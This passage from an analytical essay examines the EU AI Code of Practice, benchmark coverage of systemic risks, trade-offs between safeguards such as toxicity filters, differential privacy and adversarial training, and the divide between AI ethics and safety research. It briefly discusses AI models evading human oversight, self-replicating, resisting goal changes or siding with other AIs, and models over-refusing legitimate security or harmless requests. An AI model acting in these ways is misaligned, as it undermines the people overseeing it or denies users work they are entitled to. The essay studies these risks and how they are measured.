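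Relying on other laws can mean waiting for new legislation, as happened with sexual abuse imagery, which was also on the third draft's optional list. The EU eventually dealt with it at the level of finished systems, through the prohibition in the Digital Omnibus, but that prohibition began to apply only in December 2026, almost 21 months after the third draft.

Other participants disliked the list for different reasons. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that the chosen categories would draw effort away from risks with better recent evidence. It also doubted that anyone could handle those risks by examining only the model, outside its context. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, contains the opposite complaint, that parts of the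 draft went beyond what the Act requires.

### From a legal category to a test question

Developers need more than a list of risks to know what to measure, so the Code also lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). For loss of control, the capabilities include evading human oversight and self-replicating, and the propensities include resisting changes to the model's goals. Someone then has to write questions or tasks that test for each of these, score the answers and decide which scores are unacceptable.

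The Act requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The closest thing to a standard protocol is a public benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that anyone can run. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the Code's list such benchmarks cover.

Prandi and colleagues chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the second largest, BBQ, tests for social stereotypes. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.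 Prandi and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all the questions, allowing several labels for each.

| Item on the Code's lists | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
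| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 |
| Ability to replicate or improve itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Benchmark coverage is nearly the reverse of the Code's priorities. Discrimination, which the chairs removed from the mandatory list, has the second-highest count, while the benchmarks barely test the abilities behind three of the four mandatory risks. So a company could not get the evidence it needs under the Code from the usual benchmark scores alone.

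Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, directly test the fourth risk, harmful manipulation. The paper's coverage figure of 88.2% is misleading because it adds up the labels for hallucination, bias and several other items that might contribute to manipulation, so a question with two such labels counts twice. The count for hallucination is also inflated, because a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question can count as a hallucination. For bias, 96% of the questions come from BBQ, so a different choice of benchmarks could have made bias look neglected.

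The zeros also depend on this choice, because Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests, including SecureBio, a biology test that they list as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often examine dangerous abilities in private or with organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but say that such work lies outside any standard system of public accountability. That is a fair complaint about how little outsiders can check, but it doesn't mean that nobody runs the tests.

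### Grading models against the four risks

A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tried to make more of the evidence public in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the Code's four mandatory risks and ran them on 18 models. Many items are harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, such as a request for help with a cyberattack.

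The pipeline first gives the model each item as published. This result doesn't count towards the grade, because the item may have been in the model's training data. The pipeline then varies the wording, formality and framing, and separately prompts the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, it places the request in an invented workplace with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to finish the task. If an item has no fixed answer, two language models grade the response.

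Each model gets an average score and a worst-case score, which uses only its lowest result on each item. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72 out of 100, but Llama's worst-case score is 36 and Gemma's is 50. Across all 18 models, a model's worst-case score is 15 to 37 points lower than its average score.

Part of that drop comes from how the worst-case score is calculated. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer at random one time in ten, however the tester phrases the request. Its average score is 90. If the tester phrases each request in five ways, all five answers are safe for only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the requests, so the worst-case score is 59. The worst-case score is still useful when the danger is misuse, because an attacker can try five times and needs only one success.

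Users of the dashboard can also choose how much a model's general ability counts against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on an index of general capability and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, the combined score is

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose a capable model has *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weaker one has *s* = 50 and *c* = 20. At *w* = 0, only behaviour counts, and the capable model leads by 80 to 50. At *w* = 0.5, the capable model scores √(80 × 40), or about 57, and the weaker one scores √(50 × 80), or about 63, so the order reverses without any new test result. How far ability alone should count as danger is a judgement, which the dashboard usefully leaves to the user.

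For some risks, the grades measure much less than their labels suggest. The grade for loss of control is based on a single set of multiple-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival and whether it would side with other AI systems against people. A model's stated preferences are little evidence of whether it could evade human oversight. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on that ability in 2025.

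The pipeline has no separate category for fundamental rights because the four mandatory risks do not include one. Several tests about rights therefore appear under harmful manipulation. In one, the model loses points if it agrees with a scenario's argument for restricting a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. None of the tests checks whether a model ranks a woman's application below an identical one from a man, so a model that did this every time could still earn the top grade.

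A model can also score well on many items by refusing too much. In the worst-case results for cyber offence, Anthropic's models score 73 and Mistral's 10. On a separate test of whether models answer legitimate security questions, Anthropic's score 55 and Mistral's 99, but this test doesn't count towards the grade. A grade based on refusals can't distinguish precise safeguards from crude ones. The European Commission's final Code favours precise safeguards, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine.

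Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and state that the dashboard does not certify any model as safe or compliant. They also had a person check 96 of the altered items, and that person judged that 83% still tested the original harm. The figure was only 67% for manipulation, so some of the low scores in that category may reflect changes in what the items tested. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

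### Who decides what is good enough

Neither Bench-2-CoP nor the dashboard can be used to determine which score the law should accept. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the rest of the AI Act largely leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards, written by bodies such as CEN. The first draft of the Code described the Code as a bridge until such standards exist for general-purpose models. Following a harmonised standard, unlike following the Code, creates a presumption of compliance.

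The standards for high-risk systems are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. Their committees work by consensus among national delegations, which is slow even for familiar products. Existing international AI standards were of limited help because they mostly concern risks to the organisation using the technology, while the Act is about risks to other people.

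Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement well before the delay. Their 2021 article *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* argued that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making. The European Parliament cannot veto the standards these bodies write, and civil-society groups often lack the money and technical staff to take part effectively.

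Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt developed the objection in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). A standards body could answer the hard value questions itself, but it has no democratic mandate. It could instead write down only what everyone already agrees on, which would leave those questions to the companies.

In the hiring example from the second section, a tool with equal precision for two groups made unqualified applicants from one group four times as likely to get an interview as those from the other. If a standard prescribed equal precision, a technical committee would have decided that this result was fair, whereas a standard that asked only for "an appropriate fairness metric" would leave the decision to the supplier.

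Defenders of the system reply that the Commission keeps control. It can refuse to recognise a standard, and it can write its own specifications if a standard doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights. The EU also pays for consumer, worker and environmental groups to take part in standards work, and companies can comply without following the standards. These safeguards help less than they appear to, because a company that departs from a standard loses the presumption of compliance, and rejecting a standard lengthens a delay that has already forced the Commission to postpone the law.

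A better defence is that somebody has to turn general words into tests, and a parliament can't vote on every threshold. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt largely accept this. They propose that standards require certain tests and the publication of the results, leaving the value judgement to people with a legitimate say in the particular setting. For the hiring tool, a standard would require the supplier to report precision and both error rates for each group. The employer, its staff representatives and the courts could then argue about what is acceptable.

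The objection applies to the Code of Practice as well. Thirteen appointed experts decided whether every developer must assess discrimination, which is a question of values. They worked more openly than a standards committee usually does, publishing three drafts and answering hundreds of comments. But a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies won't sign it, which gave those companies influence that other participants lacked. *Civil society's urgent warning* expressed concern that, for this reason, the chairs were under "huge pressure" to reduce the Code's demands. The Act's negotiators also objected on constitutional grounds. Under EU case law, the essential rules of a subject belong in the legislation itself, and the negotiators did not think a code could narrow what legislators had agreed.

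## When one safeguard weakens another

Safeguards against dangerous requests, discrimination and privacy violations could interfere with one another because they act on the same model. This could happen even if a developer accepted every risk in the dispute over the Code of Practice and worked on all three problems at once. Researchers have measured such interference for toxicity filters, privacy protection and training against attacks.

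### Toxicity filters and dialect

Language models learn from web text, so they can produce insults and slurs. Developers "detoxify" them with techniques such as training them further on clean text or using a classifier to steer them away from toxic words. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four such techniques to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then measured its perplexity on tweets, which is how poorly it predicted their words. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model does no better than a guess among 20 equally likely words.

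One detoxification technique multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on the English typical of white Americans, and another technique, at an extreme setting, raised that ratio to almost 400. The gap between the dialects grew as each technique was applied more strongly.

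The classifiers' training examples cause this problem. People who label comments as toxic or harmless often misread African American English as rude. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which labellers who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words for these groups appear unusually often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these examples treats the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity, and the detoxified model learns to avoid both.

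In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) instead removed toxic documents before training. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. The model became worse at predicting every kind of text they tested, but the decline was larger for African American English than for white-aligned English, and larger for text about actresses than for text about actors.

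The same filter also protected speakers of the dialect. When human raters judged the model's continuations of tweets in African American English, the average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample was small, with 100 continuations per setting, but the result suggests that a group can benefit from a safeguard and still bear more than its share of the harm. A standard toxicity classifier still flagged some of the filtered model's outputs, but 30% of these contained the word "gay", and human raters considered most of the highest-scoring outputs harmless. A developer who kept lowering the automatic score might therefore remove mostly harmless text.

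### Dialect and language in newer systems

Biased filters are still in use, though GPT-2 is long obsolete. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) rewrote 4,616 prompts for image generators in five English dialects and ran them through several safety filters. The table shows two of these filters, the open-source NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T wrongly flagged | Toxic prompts that OpenAI's service caught |
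|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T mostly obstructs dialect speakers by flagging their harmless prompts, while OpenAI's service almost never flags a harmless prompt but catches somewhat fewer toxic ones when they are in dialect. To check whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling, Kim and colleagues added random typos that changed the prompts' numerical representation as much as dialect did. The typos hardly affected how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts.

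They also retrained a filter of the same design. When it was trained only on standard English, its false alarm rates for dialects and standard English differed by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When just 1% of the training data was in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. This is encouraging, though a language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and real speakers vary more.

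Chatbots can show the opposite pattern. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 VL, to complete sentences on sensitive topics such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user wrote "I'm Black". When the instruction was in African American English and did not mention race, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers were less sanitised. Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training makes models respond to explicit labels but miss less direct signals. Their prompts contained only one short instruction in dialect, so the result may not hold for a whole conversation.

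*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with copies stripped of their safety behaviour. The models answered harmless questions that sound alarming, and another language model judged which answer was more helpful. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. In Qwen3, by contrast, the judge preferred the stripped copy for 57% of English questions but only 45% of Thai ones. Thai speakers lost less helpfulness because the safeguards engaged less often in Thai, which also left them more exposed to harmful answers.

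On two of the three question sets, the protected models refused barely more often than the unprotected copies but gave less detailed or less practical answers. A company that counts only refusals would miss much of the loss.

The old effect therefore persists in some filters, but its direction now depends on the safeguard and the language. Safeguards can even make a model respond more similarly to different dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3.1 without safeguards adapted its style to African American English more than the normal version did.

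### Privacy noise and small groups

A model can memorise records from its training data, and an attacker may be able to extract them or find out whether a particular person's record was included. Differential privacy limits this risk. Imagine two training sets, *d* and *d′*, that differ by one record. Training involves chance, so either set could produce many different models. For any collection *S* of possible models, the guarantee is

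Pr[model from *d* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model from *d′* is in *S*] + δ

Lower values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 500 when ε is 6.23. These are worst-case limits, not estimates of what an attacker will learn.

In ordinary training, each example produces a correction to the model, called a gradient. The usual private method shortens any gradient above a fixed length, which is known as clipping, and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this method on handwritten digits. They kept about 6,000 images of most digits but only 500 of the digit 8, and trained with an ε of 6.23.

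Each training step used 256 images, including about 28 of a common digit but only two or three 8s. Each image's gradient was clipped to a maximum length of 1, so the images of a common digit could push the model up to 28 units in one direction, while the 8s could push it by less than 3. The noise in any direction was typically about 0.8, which barely disturbed what the model learned about common digits but was large compared with what the 8s could contribute. Clipping made this worse, because a model that still gets rare examples wrong produces large gradients for them, and clipping shortens large gradients the most.

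Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Clipping or noise alone reduced its accuracy on 8s to 93%. Using both reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on 2s fell only to 98%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English when these were rare in the training data.

Part of the conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy, which requires that no single record affect the model much. A model can learn about a group with few records only if each of those records has a substantial effect. Counting rare examples several times, a common fairness remedy, also conflicts with differential privacy because it breaks the limit on each record's influence.

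It is less clear how much of the loss is unavoidable. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 study that attributed most of the disparity to developers reusing settings chosen for non-private training. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had varied several settings and still found a gap of at least 20 points at every privacy level they tried, so tuning may work better for some tasks than for others.

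For language models, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that privacy training reduced stereotyping as measured by the probabilities a model gave to different sentences. The improvement did not carry over consistently to the text the models wrote or the questions they answered. These results concern only stereotyping, and a model could stereotype a small group less while still being less accurate for that group.

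### Robustness and the harder classes

An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a car for something else by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by searching for the most damaging small change to each training image and teaching the model to classify the altered image correctly. This makes most classes harder to attack, but the gains and losses vary between classes.

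In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Han Xu, Xiaorui Liu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images divided equally into ten classes.

| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, normal training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Attacked images, normal training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
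| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Accuracy fell most on images of cats, which also gained the least protection. There were as many images of cats as of cars, so rarity cannot be the reason. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) likewise found gaps between classes of equal size, which adversarial training tended to widen.

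Han Xu's group uses a simple model to explain how this can happen. Suppose each image is a single number. The easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. A classifier that minimises the total error puts the boundary at about −0.34 and misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one.

If an attacker can move any number by 0.5 towards the other class, the classifier has to act as if the centres were at −1.5 and +1.5. The best boundary then moves to about −0.08, further towards the hard class. On unattacked numbers, the error falls to 2.8% for the easy class but rises to 14.9% for the hard one. The new boundary lowers total error only under attack, because the attacker pushes many of the tightly clustered easy cases towards it. Moving the boundary then prevents more errors in the easy class than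 it adds in the hard one. The designer aimed only to minimise total error under attack, but doing so made the classifier less accurate for the hard class.

Han Xu and colleagues suggest that a face recognition system trained this way might protect some ethnic groups less than others. This is plausible but needs its own test, because the evidence is about image classes such as cats and cars, not groups of people. The gap between image classes has persisted. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reported 5 to 10% better accuracy for the worst class, and *GF-Score* (2026) lists several newer attempts to close the gap.

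When developers train language models to refuse harmful requests even if users disguise them, most models also start refusing more harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to harmless wording in the harmful training examples, which the model learns to treat as a reason to refuse. The toxicity classifiers made much the same mistake with dialect. But the trade-off is not fixed. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested a training method meant to make safeguards harder to break, and wrongful refusals rose slightly in one model and stayed level or fell slightly in the others.

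### When measures help or hurt each other

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed many such interactions and proposed a shared explanation for them. Most defences change how closely a model fits its training data or how much it memorises about individual records, and many attacks and biases depend on the same two factors. The table gives some of their results.

| Measure | Risks it tends to reduce | Risks it tends to increase |
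|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Finding out whose record was in the training data; reconstructing records | Unequal accuracy between groups; attacks with altered inputs |
| Adversarial training | Attacks with altered inputs | Finding out whose record was in the training data; unequal accuracy |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Discrimination; inferring a person's sex or race from the model's output | Finding out whose record was in the training data; attacks with altered inputs |
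| Removing unusual records | Attacks that plant bad training data | Discrimination, when the unusual records come from minorities |

Privacy and fairness can conflict in both directions. Adding noise to protect privacy makes a model less accurate for small groups. A model trained to treat those groups equally may memorise some of their members' records, which makes it easier to discover that those people were in the training data.

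But the two can also support each other. If a model's outputs look alike for women and men, they give an attacker less information about someone's sex. Duddu and colleagues used such shared factors to predict previously untested interactions. They reasoned that attackers can reconstruct records more easily when outputs differ between groups, so fairness training should make reconstruction harder, at least when each record contains few attributes. They report that experiments supported this prediction.

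The tendencies in the table have exceptions. Some researchers found that privacy training made models more resistant to altered inputs in certain settings, and an attacker who knows exactly how a developer made a model fair can sometimes still infer sensitive attributes. Most of the evidence also comes from classifiers, which are much simpler than chatbots. *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for testing these interactions, notes that no comprehensive evaluation exists yet.

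### Choosing between two versions

Suppose a company must choose between two versions of a chatbot. All the scores below are invented.

| Invented scores | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused, standard English | 3% | 3% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused, African American English | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy of the training data (ε, lower is stronger) | 3 | 8 |

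A safety team would prefer A for its refusals, an ethics team would prefer B for its smaller gap between dialects, and a data protection officer would prefer A for its lower ε. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines wrongful refusals and harmful answers together, which helps because refusing too much can raise a safety score.

Even all four scores together don't determine which version is better. Suppose a million requests include 100 dangerous ones and 50,000 harmless ones in African American English. Version A answers one dangerous request and wrongly refuses 6,000 of the harmless ones. Version B answers five and wrongly refuses 2,000. Choosing A prevents four dangerous answers but causes 4,000 more wrongful refusals, or 1,000 for each dangerous answer prevented. That may be a good trade if the dangerous answers would help someone spread a disease, but a poor one if they explain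 how to pick a lock. The company also has to compare the privacy scores, which are in different units, and ε doesn't measure how likely a leak is.

The company should first ask whether it needs to accept either version. Adding a little dialect data nearly closed the gap in Kim and colleagues' filter, and better settings or training methods have reduced other conflicts. A third version, C, might refuse as many dangerous requests as A while keeping the dialect gap as small as B's. But somebody has to ask for such a version, and the company can find the dialect gap only if it tests for one. To test on real conversations, it would have to know or guess which users speak the dialect, which is itself sensitive information.

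The developer usually decides, often through technical settings. An engineer who chooses a filter's cut-off or a value of ε is also deciding how to divide errors between groups, perhaps without knowing it. Smith and colleagues found that the product managers who could pay for further tests sometimes assume another team has dealt with the problem. Anthropic's safety framework would not bring a dialect gap to its executives' attention either, because it covers only catastrophic risks.

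Law can rule out some versions, such as one that discriminates illegally, but the EU's AI Act mostly leaves companies to judge what is "appropriate" until its standards arrive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn against collaborations in which one group handles fairness and another alignment "without addressing how the pieces interact". In a company organised like that, each team could meet its own target without anyone comparing A with B.

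## How far apart the ethics and safety research fields are, and why

The split between a company's fairness and alignment teams resembles a wider one between the research fields they draw on. Two studies have measured this wider split, one by mapping who writes papers with whom and the other by examining what researchers in each field write about the other field. Both find a large gap and argue for narrowing it, though some of their figures look more dramatic than the data justify.

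### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. They classified each author by the same rule, using all of that author's papers combined. Their co-authorship network covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and links any two who wrote a paper together.

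The figure in the first section, that 83.1% of links join researchers from the same side, comes from this network. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors chose partners without regard to field, about 51% of links would still stay within a field, because safety authors make up 55% of the group and ethics authors 45% (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51). Roytburg and Miller's own randomised comparisons confirm that chance cannot explain the much higher actual share.

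It is less clear whom the figure describes, because 2,328 authors, more than half of the network, are mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, these rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, with none left over for mixed authors. The calculation apparently either omitted mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. If it omitted them, it left out the people most likely to connect the fields.

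Roytburg and Miller also measured distance. An author is one step from a co-author, two steps from that person's other co-authors, and so on.

| Share of pairs connected within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They find that 16.9% of cross-field pairs are connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the field labels were assigned at random, and conclude that something impedes collaboration. But two ethics researchers are even less likely to be connected within five steps than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher, so part of the distance between the fields comes from how poorly connected ethics researchers are to each other. At seven steps, cross-field pairs no longer differ statistically significantly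 from the average pair within a field.

The 21.5% benchmark is also high. The average rate across all pairs of single-field authors is only about 18.6%, so the random labelling probably included mixed authors too, who seem to be better connected. The rate for cross-field pairs is less than two percentage points below 18.6%.

Much of the connection between the two fields runs through a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the link between the fields is fragile. But when they kept the network the same and shuffled which authors were labelled safety or ethics, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect distant groups whatever they study. Removing the 100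 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero, but it did the same when the labels were shuffled.

The labels are rough. In a test on papers sorted by hand, the keyword search had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model corrected much of this. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. But the model only decided whether a paper stayed in the collection. The keywords still determined its field, and the keyword lists are debatable. For example, "explainability" and "validation" count as safety terms and "copyright" as an ethics term, so a fairness paper that mentions validation is labelled mixed. The collection also excludes preprints, where safety researchers often publish first.

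### What each field's papers say about the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints. The 3,555 papers they studied include every paper presented at the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT since 2018, and a similar number of safety papers from an earlier peer-reviewed collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how substantively it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework). Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high sorts the papers into four modes, one for each combination of high or low engagement and integration.

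| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalised coexistence, researchers place both sets of concerns side by side without asking where they conflict. In critical bridging, they work on a shared problem while stating openly what the fields still disagree about. In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. One ethics paper of this last kind argues that people who fear losing control of AI are assuming systems that work far better than deployed ones often do.

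Most papers in each field never mention the other field (75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers). Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers are about twice as likely to coexist with it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper on spotting unusual data points that never mentions fairness gets the same score whether its author dislikes AI ethics, admires it or had no reason to bring it up. The total of 95.4% is better understood as a measure of how often papers in one field don't mention the other's concerns.

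Researchers in the two fields communicate little, but they share many problems. Both worry about models that nobody can explain, benchmarks that don't measure what they claim to, training data of unknown origin, and systems that fail when conditions change. They usually want solutions for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected applicant appeal, while a safety researcher wants to monitor what a model is computing. They also use different words. According to *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), one can often identify a camp by whether it describes the dangers of AI in terms of safety, ethics, security or economics.

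The two fields overlap most directly on human values. About 31% of bridging papers discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically apply a safety technique, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers, to an ethical question, such as whose judgements should count. Confronting papers discuss the same technique but question whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

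The counts are best treated as approximate. A safety researcher who presents at AIES counts as an ethics author, which can make the fields look more alike than they are. The two authors also scored a sample themselves and disagreed with the model quite often. Cohen's kappa for their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they were convinced, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

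They checked every paper that the model first placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the disengaged ones. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, the error rate could still be 2%. Across 3,373 papers, that would mean 67 overlooked papers, more than the 59 that build bridges.

Neither study measures any other pair of fields, which is the biggest omission. Researchers in computer vision and robotics might collaborate and cite one another just as rarely, and so might people in two branches of safety research. Ethics and safety researchers clearly work apart, but it is unknown whether they do so more than other specialists.

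### Competition for attention and money

Many ethicists attribute the hostility to the fields' competition for the same resources. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that other AI risks are as important and "much more urgent". It added that people who use AI recklessly or maliciously could cause any harm feared from a rogue machine, and much sooner. An essay in Noema warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

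According to this distraction argument, concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

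Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The table shows how extinction headlines changed the ratings of present harms. Capability ratings run from 1 to 5, and the others from 1 to 10.

| Rating of present harms | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
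| Capability | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The only significant change was the increase of 0.18, the opposite of what distraction would produce. Participants in every June group also considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely. The article's title is slightly too firm, but the results fit well with Hoes and Gilardi's more careful statement that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

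The experiments don't test the institutional version of the argument. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. Five headlines are also few compared with the year of such coverage that participants had already lived through. The participants were members of the public, who don't allocate research grants or draft laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same objection, accepting that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but treating agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

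The evidence from institutions is mixed. The EU Code of Practice fits the complaint, since its drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory risks but kept loss of control. US federal documents fit it poorly, because they mention unfair discrimination more often than AI pursuing its own goals. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasized tangible effects on society, such as misinformation and economic or environmental harm, more than researchers did. That comparison predates the wave of extinction warnings in autumn 2026, so the balance may have changed.

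The effect of funding is harder to trace. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites reporting that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. That is an enormous sum for a small field, which helps to explain the resentment. It doesn't show that anyone diverted the money from ethics, because a donor who fears extinction might never have paid for audits of hiring software. Showing that would require following particular funders over time to see whether they dropped one kind of work for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, but they suspect that it and other economic and political interests may be the main causes of outright confrontation.

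Even people who describe the dispute can have financial ties to it. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen discloses that his employer, a centre for AI journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving, which he calls a major player in the story.

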